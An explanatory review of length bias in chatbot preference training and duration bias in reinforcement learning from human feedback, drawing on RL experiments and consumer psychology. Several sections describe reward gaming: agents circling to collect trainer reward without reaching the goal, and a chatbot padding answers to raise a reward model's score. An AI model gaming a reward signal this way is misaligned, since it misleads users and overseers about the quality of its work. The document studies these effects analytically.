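# Length and duration bias in human feedback: why longer answers and longer episodes are judged better

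## Two kinds of human feedback and the pattern they share

Many AI systems learn from people's reactions because nobody could write the goal down as a formula. Chatbot developers collect people's choices between answers and train the chatbot towards the kind of answer that people chose. Researchers do something similar in control tasks, where an agent chooses actions step by step to steer a robot, a simulated body or a game character. People give rewards, compare short videos, or do the task themselves while a computer records them. Both approaches have had a similar side effect. Chatbots trained this way tend to write longer answers, and agents often prolong their episodes (an episode is one run of a control task, from the start to success, failure or a time limit).

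A rater, a person who compares answers, might see two replies to a question about why bread dough has to rest. One explains it correctly in three sentences, and the other makes the same point in four paragraphs and adds some tips on kneading. If she picks the longer one, that single choice doesn't show whether she found the tips useful or just thought four paragraphs looked like more work. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) checked three collections of preferences between answers and found that all three leaned slightly towards the longer answer.

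A trainer (a person who gives reward and punishment while an agent acts) might teach a robot to reach the goal in a maze by rewarding it whenever it moves closer. The robot can then earn a reward, wander away, and come back to earn another. If each lap brings in more reward than punishment, a robot that maximises its total reward never enters the goal, because arriving ends the episode and no reward comes after that. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such a loop a positive circuit. They observed it in a task where a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Five agents each learned from a different trainer's feedback, and all five repeated a loop of movements until the time limit.

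Length bias is a tendency to score a longer answer higher than its quality warrants. Duration bias is a tendency of a learned control reward to favour longer episodes more than the task warrants. They differ because in length bias the rater chose a long answer over a short one, while in duration bias the trainer never compared a long episode with a short one.

### What people see and what they give

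For chatbots, the rater usually sees a prompt and two finished answers, and chooses the better one. Both answers are shown in full, so the rater can see how long each one is. The resulting record contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but not the reason for the choice.

With live reward, by contrast, people judge individual moves as they happen. In one of Knox and Stone's experiments, people recruited online trained a simulated robot in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves and the robot moved about every 800 milliseconds. Two keys stood for +1 and −1. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports that trainers knew that faster pressing meant stronger feedback, but did not know the keys' numerical values. Because people react late, the software spread each key press over the last few moves, then fitted a model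 of how much reward the trainer would give for each action in each place. Trainers were never asked how long the whole run should take.

Those verdicts can also be misread. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) surveys work in which people who had only a reward button used it both to reward past actions and to hint at what the agent should do next. A press meant as "yes, keep going that way" is then recorded as a reward for an action already taken.

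Comparing clips falls somewhere in between. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of videos, each one to two seconds long, of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated body. The contractor could pick a clip, call a tie or click "can't tell", and took three to five seconds over a typical pair. Contractors gave about 700 judgments for a simulated robot and about 5,500 for a game. The researchers told them to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to go only by what they saw in it. For the Atari games, they were also to ignore how the agent had reached the situation shown, including how many lives it had left. Within a task the two clips had the same number of steps, so a rater could not have favoured the longer one. Raters also could not see how long either full episode lasted.

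Demonstrators do the task themselves instead of judging it. They might steer a robot with a joystick or move its joints by hand while the computer records the situations and the actions. The demonstrator can also be an expert program. The learning agent may copy the recorded actions directly, or researchers may infer a reward function that would explain them. A demonstration has a duration, but the recording alone doesn't show whether it took forty seconds because the task needs forty seconds, because the joystick was awkward, or because the goal was to stay upright for as long as possible.

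### From choices to scores

Comparisons have to become numbers before an agent can learn from them. Both Singhal and colleagues and Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning wins and losses into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the scores of the two options. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. The scores come from a reward model, a function fitted to human feedback that scores an answer or a step of behaviour. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even on easy pairs.

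The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of the predicted choices. A bias towards length therefore affects a prediction only if it changes that gap. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 to an answer's score for every token (a word or piece of a word). If one of two otherwise equally good answers is 100 tokens longer, it scores 1 point higher, and the formula gives it a 73% chance of being chosen.

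The main structural difference between the two fields is what R stands for. The standard reward model for a chatbot takes the prompt and the finished answer and returns one number. Christiano and colleagues fit a reward for each step and sum these rewards to score a clip. They don't discount within the clip, so they in effect assume that raters don't care when in the clip something happens.

### Return, discounting and termination

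Reinforcement learning, the family of methods that trains an agent by trial and error on a reward, is built around a sum. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The r's are the rewards of successive steps. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At 1, every reward counts in full. At 0, only the next reward counts, so the agent tries to maximize its immediate reward. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also interprets γ as an assumption that the interaction will stop at the next step with probability 1 − γ.

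Discounting can make an agent hurry. If an agent's only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, then with γ at 1 it gets the same return whether it walks straight there or dawdles, as a navigation example in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows. With γ at 0.99, by the overview's figures, arriving in 15 steps is worth 0.86 and arriving in 17 is worth 0.84. The penalty for the two wasted steps is small, but discounting always favours arriving sooner.

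The result is different when each step has its own reward. If the reward is 0.1 per step and γ is 1, a run of 19 steps returns 1.9 and a run of 300 steps returns 30. If the reward is −0.1 per step, the short run scores higher, at −1.9 against −30, even though the task and the behaviour haven't changed. Adding a bonus of 10 to the final step of the short run in the first version raises its return to 11.9, which is still less than 30. Heavier discounting reverses the order, because with γ at 0.9 the short run with its bonus returns about 2.4 and the long run about 1.0.

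Termination is the event that ends an episode. Textbooks treat a terminal state as one that leads only to itself, with a reward of 0 from then on. Ending an episode is therefore a loss if the expected total reward from continuing is above 0, and a gain if it is below 0. Which case holds depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine this, because a constant added to every step's reward cancels out.

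Researchers know that episode endings can cause problems and often design their experiments to avoid them. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes. Falling over no longer ended an episode for their simulated robots, which instead had to learn a penalty for it, and their Atari agents received no signal when a game ended. An ending caused by the agent's behaviour reveals information about the task, and they wanted that information to come only from human feedback. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), which also studies learning from preferences, uses a discount factor of 0.999 in a maze-like task that would normally need none, because an agent there may avoid the ending forever, and without discounting the calculation would then never converge.

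A chatbot's reward model has no equivalent of the 0.1 per step. It scores the finished answer once, so raising every score by 5 changes neither which answer wins nor which answer training favours. If such a model rewards length, it must have learned to treat length as a feature of good answers. The training that Singhal and colleagues describe also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. This penalty does build up token by token on average, because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, but if anything it works against length.

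### Where length can get in

A preference for length can begin in the judgment, when a person picks the longer of two equally good answers. This is how most people understand a bias towards long answers. It is hard to establish because longer answers usually contain more content.

Length bias can also come from how the data was collected, without a biased judge. Of the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined, only one contained choices by hired human raters. In another, made up of technical questions from the StackExchange websites, a program derived the preferences from the number of upvotes each answer had received. In the third, a language model wrote both answers under different instructions, for example with a request to be unhelpful added for the answer meant to lose, and those instructions determined which answer was labeled as preferred. Longer answers still won more often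 than not in this third dataset, although no person had compared them. A preference for longer answers in a dataset is therefore weak evidence about human taste until someone has checked how the pairs were made. The collection method can also prevent length from having an effect, as when the clips being compared are equally long.

The learning procedure can also contribute to the bias. A reward model may rely on length more than the human choices behind it justify, since length is easier to detect than quality, and training can then make answers longer and longer. Singhal and colleagues attribute most of the bias to reward models. Knox and Stone tested whether the learning procedure has a similar effect in control tasks. They kept the reward models they had fitted to earlier trainers' feedback fixed and changed only the discount factor. As the discount factor rose towards 1, the agents performed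 worse on the task but collected more predicted human reward. The human judgments and the data were identical in every condition, so the change in behaviour had to come from how the algorithm used them.

### Three meanings of "one cause"

Whether length bias and duration bias share a cause depends on what counts as a shared cause. There are at least three candidates, and they lead to different predictions.

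One possible explanation is that people take more of something as better, whether it is text or behaviour. If so, raters should prefer the longer option in both settings when quality is held fixed. Testing this in control tasks requires showing raters whole episodes or clips of unequal length, so that they can see how long the behaviour took. If raters showed this preference with text but not with robots, it could still explain length bias in text, but not a pattern common to both settings.

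Another possible explanation is that length really does correlate with quality in both cases. Longer answers often contain more, as Singhal and colleagues grant, and a simulated walker that is still going after a minute has at least not fallen over. A rater or reward model could use length as a proxy for quality because it is easier to see. If so, the shorter option should win when the task is to reach a door quickly or the question needs only a one-line answer. But raters and models can also carry the proxy over to tasks where it doesn't hold, and from outside that looks just like a habit. The cleanest test would use raters or models whose experience comes mostly from tasks where shorter is better.

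The remaining possible cause is that rewards are summed over an episode. Small positive rewards add up over a long episode, so summing would produce a bias even if no human judgment favoured length. Najar and Chetouani make this point about positive circuits, which they say come with using extra rewards to guide learning, regardless of who or what supplies them. If this explanation is right, the bias should reverse when the typical step has a negative reward, and fade as the discount factor falls. But for summing to cause both biases, chatbot training would also have to add up some positive reward for each token.

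The three explanations differ most clearly in a task where the only aim is to finish fast and raters watch complete episodes. If raters favour length out of habit, some will still prefer the longer run. If they sensibly use length as a proxy, they will choose the quicker one. The arithmetic explanation doesn't predict which run raters will prefer, and an agent trained on their step-by-step rewards could keep circling even if they all preferred speed.

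## When longer behaviour and longer answers really are better

A rater who favours length will usually be right if longer episodes mostly come from better agents and longer answers mostly contain more of what the user needs. A reward model fitted to her choices will then usually be right too. In many control tasks, better agents have longer episodes because an episode ends when the agent fails. A chatbot's answer doesn't end when it makes a mistake, so whether a longer answer is better depends on what the extra words contain.

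### Failure cuts an episode short

A simulated walker's episode ends when it falls, so a walker that falls at step 40 produces an episode of 40 steps, however well it walked until then. It has to stay upright for 1,000 steps to produce an episode of that length.

Take an agent that fails with the same probability p at every step, in a task with a time limit of H steps. The chance that it is still going after t steps is (1 − p)^t. Adding up these chances from t = 0 to t = H − 1 gives the average duration of its episodes:

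mean duration = (1 − (1 − p)^H) / p

With a limit of 1,000 steps, an agent that fails with probability 0.01 per step lasts about 100 steps on average, while one that fails with probability 0.001 lasts about 632.

Even a single run is good evidence of which agent is better. The weaker agent gets past step 300 in about 5% of its runs, and the better one in about 74%. If a rater thinks she is equally likely to be watching either agent and sees it still upright at step 300, she should put the odds at about 15 to 1 that it is the better one. If she watches one run of each, the longer run belongs to the better agent about 91% of the time.

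The time limit makes duration weaker evidence when the agents are very reliable. An agent with a failure probability of 0.0001 is ten times as reliable again, but the average only rises from 632 steps to 952. If a rater compares one run from each agent, both reach the limit in about a third of the pairs, and she can't tell those runs apart by duration. Duration also measures only how well the agent avoids failure, so a walker that stands still for 1,000 steps scores as well as one that crosses the room in that time.

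### Learning from the wrong reward

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found cases where duration is so closely linked to quality that it can stand in for the reward. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out. One of their tasks was the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Its proper reward is 1 for every step it stays up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. They replaced this reward with zero everywhere, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the proper reward multiplied by −1, and then trained agents on the altered recordings.

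The table shows the results for an algorithm called ATAC. Each cell gives the score under the proper reward, followed by the average number of steps per episode, out of a possible 1,000. Random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Source of the recordings | The recordings themselves | Direct copying | Proper reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
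| Random behaviour | 1.2 (22) | 3.6 (93) | 5.6 (79) | 22.6 (714) | 18.4 (553) | 30.5 (959) |
| A mediocre agent | 44.3 (457) | 53.3 (541) | 84.8 (808) | 94.0 (1,000) | 92.3 (999) | 91.5 (998) |
| Several agents of mixed skill | 15.0 (197) | 26.7 (345) | 101.5 (1,000) | 65.7 (905) | 77.2 (909) | 48.1 (910) |

With the mediocre agent's recordings, agents trained on any of the three wrong rewards did better than the one trained on the right reward. The negated reward takes away a point for every step the hopper stays upright, but the agent trained on it stayed upright for 998 of 1,000 steps.

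A small grid world illustrates the mechanism. Touching a key earns +1 and touching lava earns −1. The agents learn from poor recordings. Recordings that touch lava end there, while the others run to the time limit, and a run that reaches the key is treated as staying there forever. An agent that copied these recordings directly failed, but one that learned from them with a pessimistic algorithm reached the key, and it learned the same behaviour from all three wrong rewards.

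Pessimism here means assuming the worst about anything the data don't cover. The grid-world algorithm subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each action. The penalty is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in that place in the data, so an action with 100 recordings loses a tenth as much as an action with one. Where a recording ends early, as it does at the lava, the algorithm gives the unknown continuation the lowest possible value. The plan that stays among recorded situations longest then gets the highest estimate, almost regardless of the reward labels. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct.

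The instinct helps only if longer episodes in the data also tend to be better ones. Li and colleagues call this property "length bias", but they use the term for a property of a dataset, not for people's preference for long answers. The hopper data have it because every fall ends a recording. In the mediocre agent's recordings, score is almost proportional to length, partly because the proper reward gives 1 per step for staying up.

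They also state the property as a formal condition. Charge an agent 1 for every step at which it does something that the data don't contain, and 0 otherwise. Let δ be a cap on the discounted sum of these charges. The data have length bias if every way of behaving that stays under the cap earns a return that falls short of the best possible by at most

(ε + O(δ)) / (1 − γ)

Here ε is a small loss per step, γ is the discount factor, and O(δ) is a term that shrinks at least in proportion to δ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. If ε is 0.01, an agent that never strays from the data loses at most 1 of those 100 points. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm with enough such data will come close to the best return, whichever reward between −1 and 1 it learns from. The proof requires some technical assumptions and data that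 include everything the best agent would do.

Two ways of collecting data satisfy the condition. One is to stop recording as soon as the reward drops more than ε below its maximum. The other is to block any action that would reduce long-run reward by more than ε even if the best agent took over afterwards. Both resemble how a careful engineer stops an expensive robot before it breaks. Longer runs in the data are then better because the people collecting it ended the bad runs early.

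If this account is right, wrong rewards should stop working when every recording has the same length. The half-cheetah, a simulated runner, tests this because its episodes always last 1,000 steps. On a mix of mediocre and expert recordings, ATAC scored 91.5 with the proper reward and between 41.0 and 46.4 with the wrong ones, below the 67.9 for direct copying. The wrong rewards did no harm on purely expert recordings, because an agent that stays close to an expert's behaviour performs like an expert. Shin, Dragan and Brown had also seen offline algorithms do well with zero or random rewards, and had guessed that the algorithms were in effect imitating when trained on expert data. The third row of the table also fits this account, because recordings of agents of mixed skill contain many ways of staying up, some much better than others, and the algorithm needs a proper reward to choose between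 them.

The agents trained on wrong rewards had some outside help. For each dataset and reward, the researchers tried four degrees of pessimism and kept the one that scored best under the proper reward. They also deleted the falls from the altered hopper data, because an agent could otherwise stay within the data by falling over. To check how much this mattered, they deleted the falls while keeping the proper reward. With the mediocre agent's recordings, ATAC's score changed little, from 84.8 to 88.1. With the random recordings, it rose from 5.6 to 18.8, so the deletion probably explains most of the wrong rewards' advantage in the first row. The choice of algorithm also matters. CQL, another popular offline method, mostly failed when it had to learn a two-legged version of the task from wrong rewards.

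### When a good run is a short one

In a task where the agent has to reach a goal, success ends the episode, so a longer mean duration indicates a worse agent. Let p now be the chance per step of reaching the goal. With the same time limit, the formula for mean duration gives the same figures as before, about 100 steps for an agent with p = 0.01 and about 632 for an agent with p = 0.001.

In many tasks, a run can end in either success or failure. Suppose one agent falls with probability 0.009 per step and reaches the goal with probability 0.001, and a second agent has the reverse probabilities. Both agents' runs average about 100 steps, but the first succeeds in about 10% of them and the second in about 90%. A rater who knows only how long the runs lasted cannot tell the agents apart, but seeing the last second of each run would give the rater a good idea of which agent is better.

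Li and colleagues also tried their wrong rewards on 15 goal-reaching tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as inserting a peg or opening a drawer. The data for each task were 10 recordings of a hand-written program and 100 of a noisy version of it. Failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. The random and negated rewards were never below zero in these tasks, so a long failure generally had a much higher return than a quick success. An algorithm that maximised the recorded return should therefore have learned to prolong the task. ATAC nevertheless inserted the peg in 83% to 92% of attempts after learning from the wrong rewards, against 58% for direct copying. It opened the drawer in only 35% to 69% of attempts, against 88% for copying, but it also did worse than copying on that task with the proper reward.

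The result depends on how the researchers labelled the endings. They marked success as a true ending, which the algorithm treats as staying at the goal forever, and a time-out as the point where the data run out. A success after 80 steps therefore counted as endless, and a failure as 500 steps long. In the original version of these tasks, success isn't marked as an ending, so every run lasts 500 steps and the data generally contain nothing useful for a survival instinct. The better runs were longer only in the way the algorithm counted length, and would have looked shorter to anyone watching the videos.

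### What the extra words contain

Someone who asks why her bread didn't rise may need to hear about old yeast, cold water, too much salt and a draughty kitchen. A longer answer can cover all four causes, give the steps of a test to tell them apart, and warn her about when the test fails.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate content from length. Their judge was mostly a language model, not a person. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to 805 instructions, and one answer in each pair was a reference that GPT-4 itself had written. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the tested answer beats the reference. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer has two parts:

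quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer, whatever its length. It drops if the answer is wrong, offensive or self-contradictory. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, a statistical estimate of how much information the answer contains beyond what the question determines.

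To test desirability, they changed the character of the answers while keeping the information measure roughly steady. Answers pasted three times over, which tripled their length but added no information, won less than half of their comparisons. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail lost clearly, as did illogical and toxic ones. GPT-4 as a judge therefore doesn't reward length alone. To test information mass, they asked only for answers to be concise or detailed, and the win rate rose with the information measure. They also had GPT-4 write answers within set word limits and compared these with the ordinary reference answers, which averaged 364 words.

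| Average length in words | Information measure | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

From the first row to the last, the word count grows more than sixfold, but the information measure grows by only a quarter. Each additional hundred words adds less new information. In the last row, the information measure is still rising, but the win rate has started to fall.

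Hu and colleagues attribute that fall to lower desirability, for example because very long answers become less consistent. They may be right, but they didn't measure desirability separately there. This is a weakness of the whole scheme, because any result that information fails to explain can be attributed to desirability. The simple sum also gives a piece of information the same value whatever the question, which can't be right for a question that needs only a yes or no.

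In a smaller check, 25 professionals and researchers in the technology industry broadly agreed with the model judge. Against the ordinary reference, they chose the concise answer in 10.8% of pairs and the detailed one in 61.6%, compared with 16.0% and 65.8% for GPT-4. The raters then compared the same answers with references from the same 200-word length band. The detailed answers now won 56.0%, so about half of their lead over an even split had gone. The concise answers rose to 29.6%, still well below half, which suggests that the instruction to be brief had made them worse in ways other than length. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 wrote the new references to a word limit, and shortening or lengthening an answer to fit a limit can make it worse.

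### Where brevity is better

One question in that study asked whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 as judge picked a very long answer, while the human raters picked a shorter one because the question was too simple to need a long answer.

Each extra claim is also another chance to be wrong. If each claim in an answer has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with five claims is entirely correct about 90% of the time, and one with 20 claims about 67% of the time. In a control task where any mistake ends the episode, the episode's length shows how long the controller went without a mistake. The length of a chatbot's answer doesn't show this, because the chatbot can get its third sentence wrong and write another 20.

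Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, give an example in which a user asks for the name of a park in a photograph. One answer says that the picture doesn't show the name. The other gives a name and claims that it is carved on a bench. Human raters chose the first answer, which is correct but less informative. A model acting as judge chose the second, although the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the picture didn't show the name.

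The judge's error came from a rule that usually works. In one benchmark of such comparisons, people preferred the more informative answer in about 68% of pairs (GPT-4o had labelled which answer was more informative from the text alone). Always choosing the more informative answer, without looking at the picture, would match people's preferences about 68% of the time. GPT-4o, which was given the picture, matched them 66% of the time. Its accuracy was 59 percentage points lower on the pairs where people had preferred the less informative answer. When Zou and colleagues rebalanced the benchmark so that the rule was right only half the time, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%, barely above chance.

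Making the answers equally long reduced GPT-4o's gap from 59 points to about 45. Part of these judges' apparent preference for length is therefore a preference for information, which is itself only a proxy for correctness.

### How a useful clue becomes a bias

People may also favour length out of habit, but a real correlation between length and quality is enough to start a bias, because a reward model can use length as a shortcut. A model has to compare the answer with the picture to detect a wrong park name, but it can measure length from the text alone. The shortcut does little damage as long as the reward model scores answers like those it was trained on.

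Training a chatbot to maximise a reward model's scores can weaken the link between length and usefulness. Suppose that in the recorded answers every extra 100 words brought one more useful fact on average, and that the reward model learned to give one point per 100 words. The chatbot can now gain a point by adding a fact or by adding 100 words of padding, and padding is easier to produce. After enough training, its answers are longer and score higher, but they may contain no more useful facts than before. The correlation was real in the original answers, whose writers had nothing to gain from padding.

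Duration and score also diverged in the hopper control task. With the negated reward, ATAC's agent lasted 959 steps and scored 30.5 after learning from random behaviour, and lasted 998 steps and scored 91.5 after learning from the mediocre agent. Both agents stayed up almost to the limit, so the first presumably moved forward much less. Longer episodes did tend to score higher in the random recordings, which averaged 22 steps, but pessimistic learning from those recordings produced an agent that lasted almost to the limit with less than a third of an expert's score.

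In text, length is easier to separate from quality when the task is a mathematics problem, because a correct solution can get longer without becoming more correct. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had a language model solve school-level problems and collected a correct and an incorrect solution to each. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then had the model lengthen the correct solutions to an average of 477 words, and checked how often five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. An older reward model did no better than chance on the original solutions but chose the correct one at a high rate once it was the longer of the two, so a test using only the lengthened solutions would have overstated its ability to judge mathematics.

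Several newer reward models had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues found that length significantly affected the scores from all five models, in one direction or the other, even though the lengthened solutions were as correct as the originals.

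## Why people take length or duration as a sign of quality

A rater who isn't a doctor can't easily tell whether a chatbot's answer about chest pain is right, but she can immediately see that one answer is four times as long as another. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists were studying how people judge things when quality is hard to assess, using fitness classes, advertisements and painful medical procedures. In some experiments people treated length or duration as a sign of quality, but in others they almost ignored how long an experience had lasted when they looked back on it. Only one of these lines of research used AI-generated text, so we can only infer how the other findings apply to raters and trainers.

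### Two hours for forty dollars

Getting much fitter requires training for a long time, so people easily assume that a longer programme will make them fitter. It may not, because the trainer and the exercises matter too. In *The Duration Heuristic*, Yeung and Soman (2007) give that name to the tendency to evaluate a service by its duration instead of its content.

In their first experiment, 97 students in Singapore read about a fitness programme that offered half an hour of personal training, half an hour of practice alone, and then the use of a sauna and steam room. Some read that the programme lasted two hours, with the last hour for the sauna. Others read that it lasted one hour, after which they could use the sauna for as long as they liked. The one-hour programme was at least as good, since it offered the same training and no limit on sauna time. Yet students who were told that the programme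 cost $40 rated the two-hour version higher, at 6.44 on a scale from 1 to 9, against 4.73 for the one-hour version. Students who saw no price rated the one-hour version slightly higher, at 5.76 against 5.08.

Yeung and Soman argue that most people don't know whether an hour is a lot for a fitness programme, so the figure alone means little to them. A price lets them work out how many minutes they get for each dollar. To test this, the researchers made that calculation harder for some of 100 students in Toronto by offering four sessions as a $160 monthly pass instead of four separate $40 tickets. The two-hour version led by 1.86 points with separate tickets, but by only 0.64 with the pass.

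People can also judge quality by duration without a price if they already know what is normal. In another experiment, researchers gave 193 students the same two descriptions with no price. They told some students that the gym would open in their city and that they might win a package of sessions, which gave these students a reason to read carefully. They told the others that it would open only in other cities.

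| Students | Two-hour version | One-hour version |
|---|---|---|
| Had trained regularly, little reason to read carefully | 7.16 | 5.86 |
| Had trained regularly, good reason to read carefully | 6.30 | 7.09 |
| Had never trained regularly, little reason to read carefully | 6.86 | 6.63 |
| Had never trained regularly, good reason to read carefully | 6.00 | 6.56 |

Only students who knew gyms and had little reason to read carefully clearly favoured the longer programme. They knew enough to recognise two hours as long, but didn't look closely at what the second hour contained. The evidence that both conditions are needed is weaker than the table suggests, because the overall test of whether the effect of duration depended on both experience and motivation was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Yeung and Soman rely instead on comparisons they had planned in advance.

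### The slow locksmith

Longer fitness programmes often achieve more, so it is sensible to guess that a longer one is better. But a locksmith's customer wants to get back indoors quickly. Yeung and Soman asked 100 students to imagine that they were locked out and that a locksmith charged them $25. Half of the students imagined that the job took 5 minutes, and the other half that it took 20.

Students who first judged whether the price was reasonable rated it 5.88 out of 9 for the 20-minute job and 4.68 for the 5-minute job. Students who first rated the locksmith's efficiency gave the price 4.88 for the 20-minute job and 5.60 for the 5-minute job. Both groups rated the quick job as more efficient. They also didn't think the slow locksmith had faced a harder lock, which would have been a good reason to pay him more.

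The researchers then tested this on real customers of a hardware store in Illinois, who paid $35 for a locksmith's work and filled in a short survey afterwards. The 64 responses came from jobs that took about 5 or about 15 minutes. Customers who were asked only about the price rated it more reasonable after a slow job (5.81) than after a quick one (4.17). The pattern reversed among customers who rated efficiency first, with the price scoring 3.43 after a slow job and 6.13 after a quick one. The locksmiths worked as usual and reported which jobs fitted the two durations, so quick and slow jobs may have differed in other ways, although the researchers left out unusually difficult locks.

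People can think a locksmith who works for twenty minutes deserves his fee more than one who works for five, without thinking that the slower locksmith did better work. Yeung and Soman acknowledge that their locksmith studies measured only what people thought of the price. People who rate chatbots normally judge quality and pay nothing, so the fitness experiments, where people also rated the programme itself, are the closer comparison. The locksmith studies are more useful for showing how easily a question about efficiency can reverse a judgment. The people who thought the slow job was better value already knew it was inefficient, but they didn't use that knowledge until they were asked about efficiency.

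### Signs of effort and the number of arguments

People may also favour a long answer because it looks like more work. In *The Effort Heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) proposed that people judge a product's quality partly by the effort its maker put in. In *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated the first two of the three original experiments and confirmed the result of the second but not the first. A revised version of the first gave mixed results.

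One reason may be that people interpret effort differently. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of Great Art and Untalented Artists*, reminded some people that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent. In another version, they changed only whether people judged the work's quality or the artist's talent first. Whether people inferred quality from effort depended on which idea they had in mind, and, as with the locksmith, an earlier question was enough to change how they interpreted the same fact. Someone who thinks of talent can take long hours as a sign that the artist struggled.

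Apparent effort is an especially poor clue to the quality of a chatbot's answer. A person who writes four careful paragraphs has probably spent longer on the question than someone who writes one, but a language model can add three paragraphs in seconds. A rater used to human writers might give the longer answer credit for work that nobody did. None of these experiments on effort tested whether raters do this.

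Research on persuasion suggests that people also take the number of arguments as a sign of quality. *Access to Attitude Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which people who seemed to be judging by rule of thumb agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. The paper links this result to a more general rule by which long messages persuade better than short ones. Readers can see that a message has many arguments without much thought, but they have to think about an argument to tell whether it is good.

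Nine arguments usually take more words than three, so that experiment doesn't show whether people responded to the number of arguments or to the length. If they responded to the number, a chatbot's answer with nine short bullet points could be judged better than a longer answer that develops three points properly.

In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann tested whether people judge differently when they have more at stake. Students read a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments, in which either a sports celebrity or an ordinary citizen recommended the product. The number of arguments didn't vary. Argument strength mattered more to students for whom the product was relevant, and the celebrity mattered more to the others. Similarly, in Yeung and Soman's second experiment, the experienced students looked past the duration when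 they had a reason to care. A rater who works through hundreds of answers to other people's questions may have less reason to care than the person who asked.

### Longer explanations from a chatbot

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how people react to text written by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. These models are old now, but the main interest here is the people reading the text. Each model first answered multiple-choice or trivia questions and then wrote explanations for its answers. In the experiment on length, 179 people each saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct.

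The explanations came in three lengths. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34 words. The third kind had about 9 words and contained only the answer and a statement of confidence. The researchers varied this statement separately, so explanations of every length could be worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The answer stayed the same across these versions, so a longer explanation could not make it more accurate.

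People gave the highest probabilities after long explanations, lower ones after short explanations, and the lowest after the bare statement. Steyvers and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 25 for the difference between long and short explanations, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it didn't. The factor was above 100 for the difference between short explanations and the bare statement.

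Longer explanations contain more reasons, and good reasons could rightly make a reader more confident. But if she were using them well, her confidence should rise more for correct answers than for wrong ones. The extra words raised people's confidence in wrong answers as well as correct ones. The researchers measured how well people told the two apart by the chance that a person had given a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. People reached 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, and the statistical evidence favours no real difference between them.

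Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they overruled the model in the multiple-choice experiments, 33% of their answers were right, compared with 39% of the model's answers to the same questions. The results may not apply to experts. Participants also saw one explanation at a time and judged whether the answer was correct. Steyvers and colleagues therefore found that length raises trust, which is slightly different from preferring the longer of two answers.

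### When people ignore how long something lasted

The evidence so far suggests that people often give weight to length and duration, but research begun by Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues found that people may give almost no weight to how long a pleasant or painful experience lasted. Ariely and Loewenstein (2000) review and then test this work in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*

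In two studies, the duration of an experience explained little of how people rated it as a whole. If people judged experiences by adding up their moments, as economists often do and much as reinforcement learning computes a return, twenty minutes of steady pain would seem about twice as bad as ten. Redelmeier and Kahneman asked patients to rate the total pain of a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel that lasted between 4 and 67 minutes. The ratings did not correlate significantly with duration. Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people short and long versions of pleasant film clips, such as a puppy playing, and unpleasant ones, such as an amputation. After they accounted for the strongest and final feelings, duration made little difference to the overall ratings.

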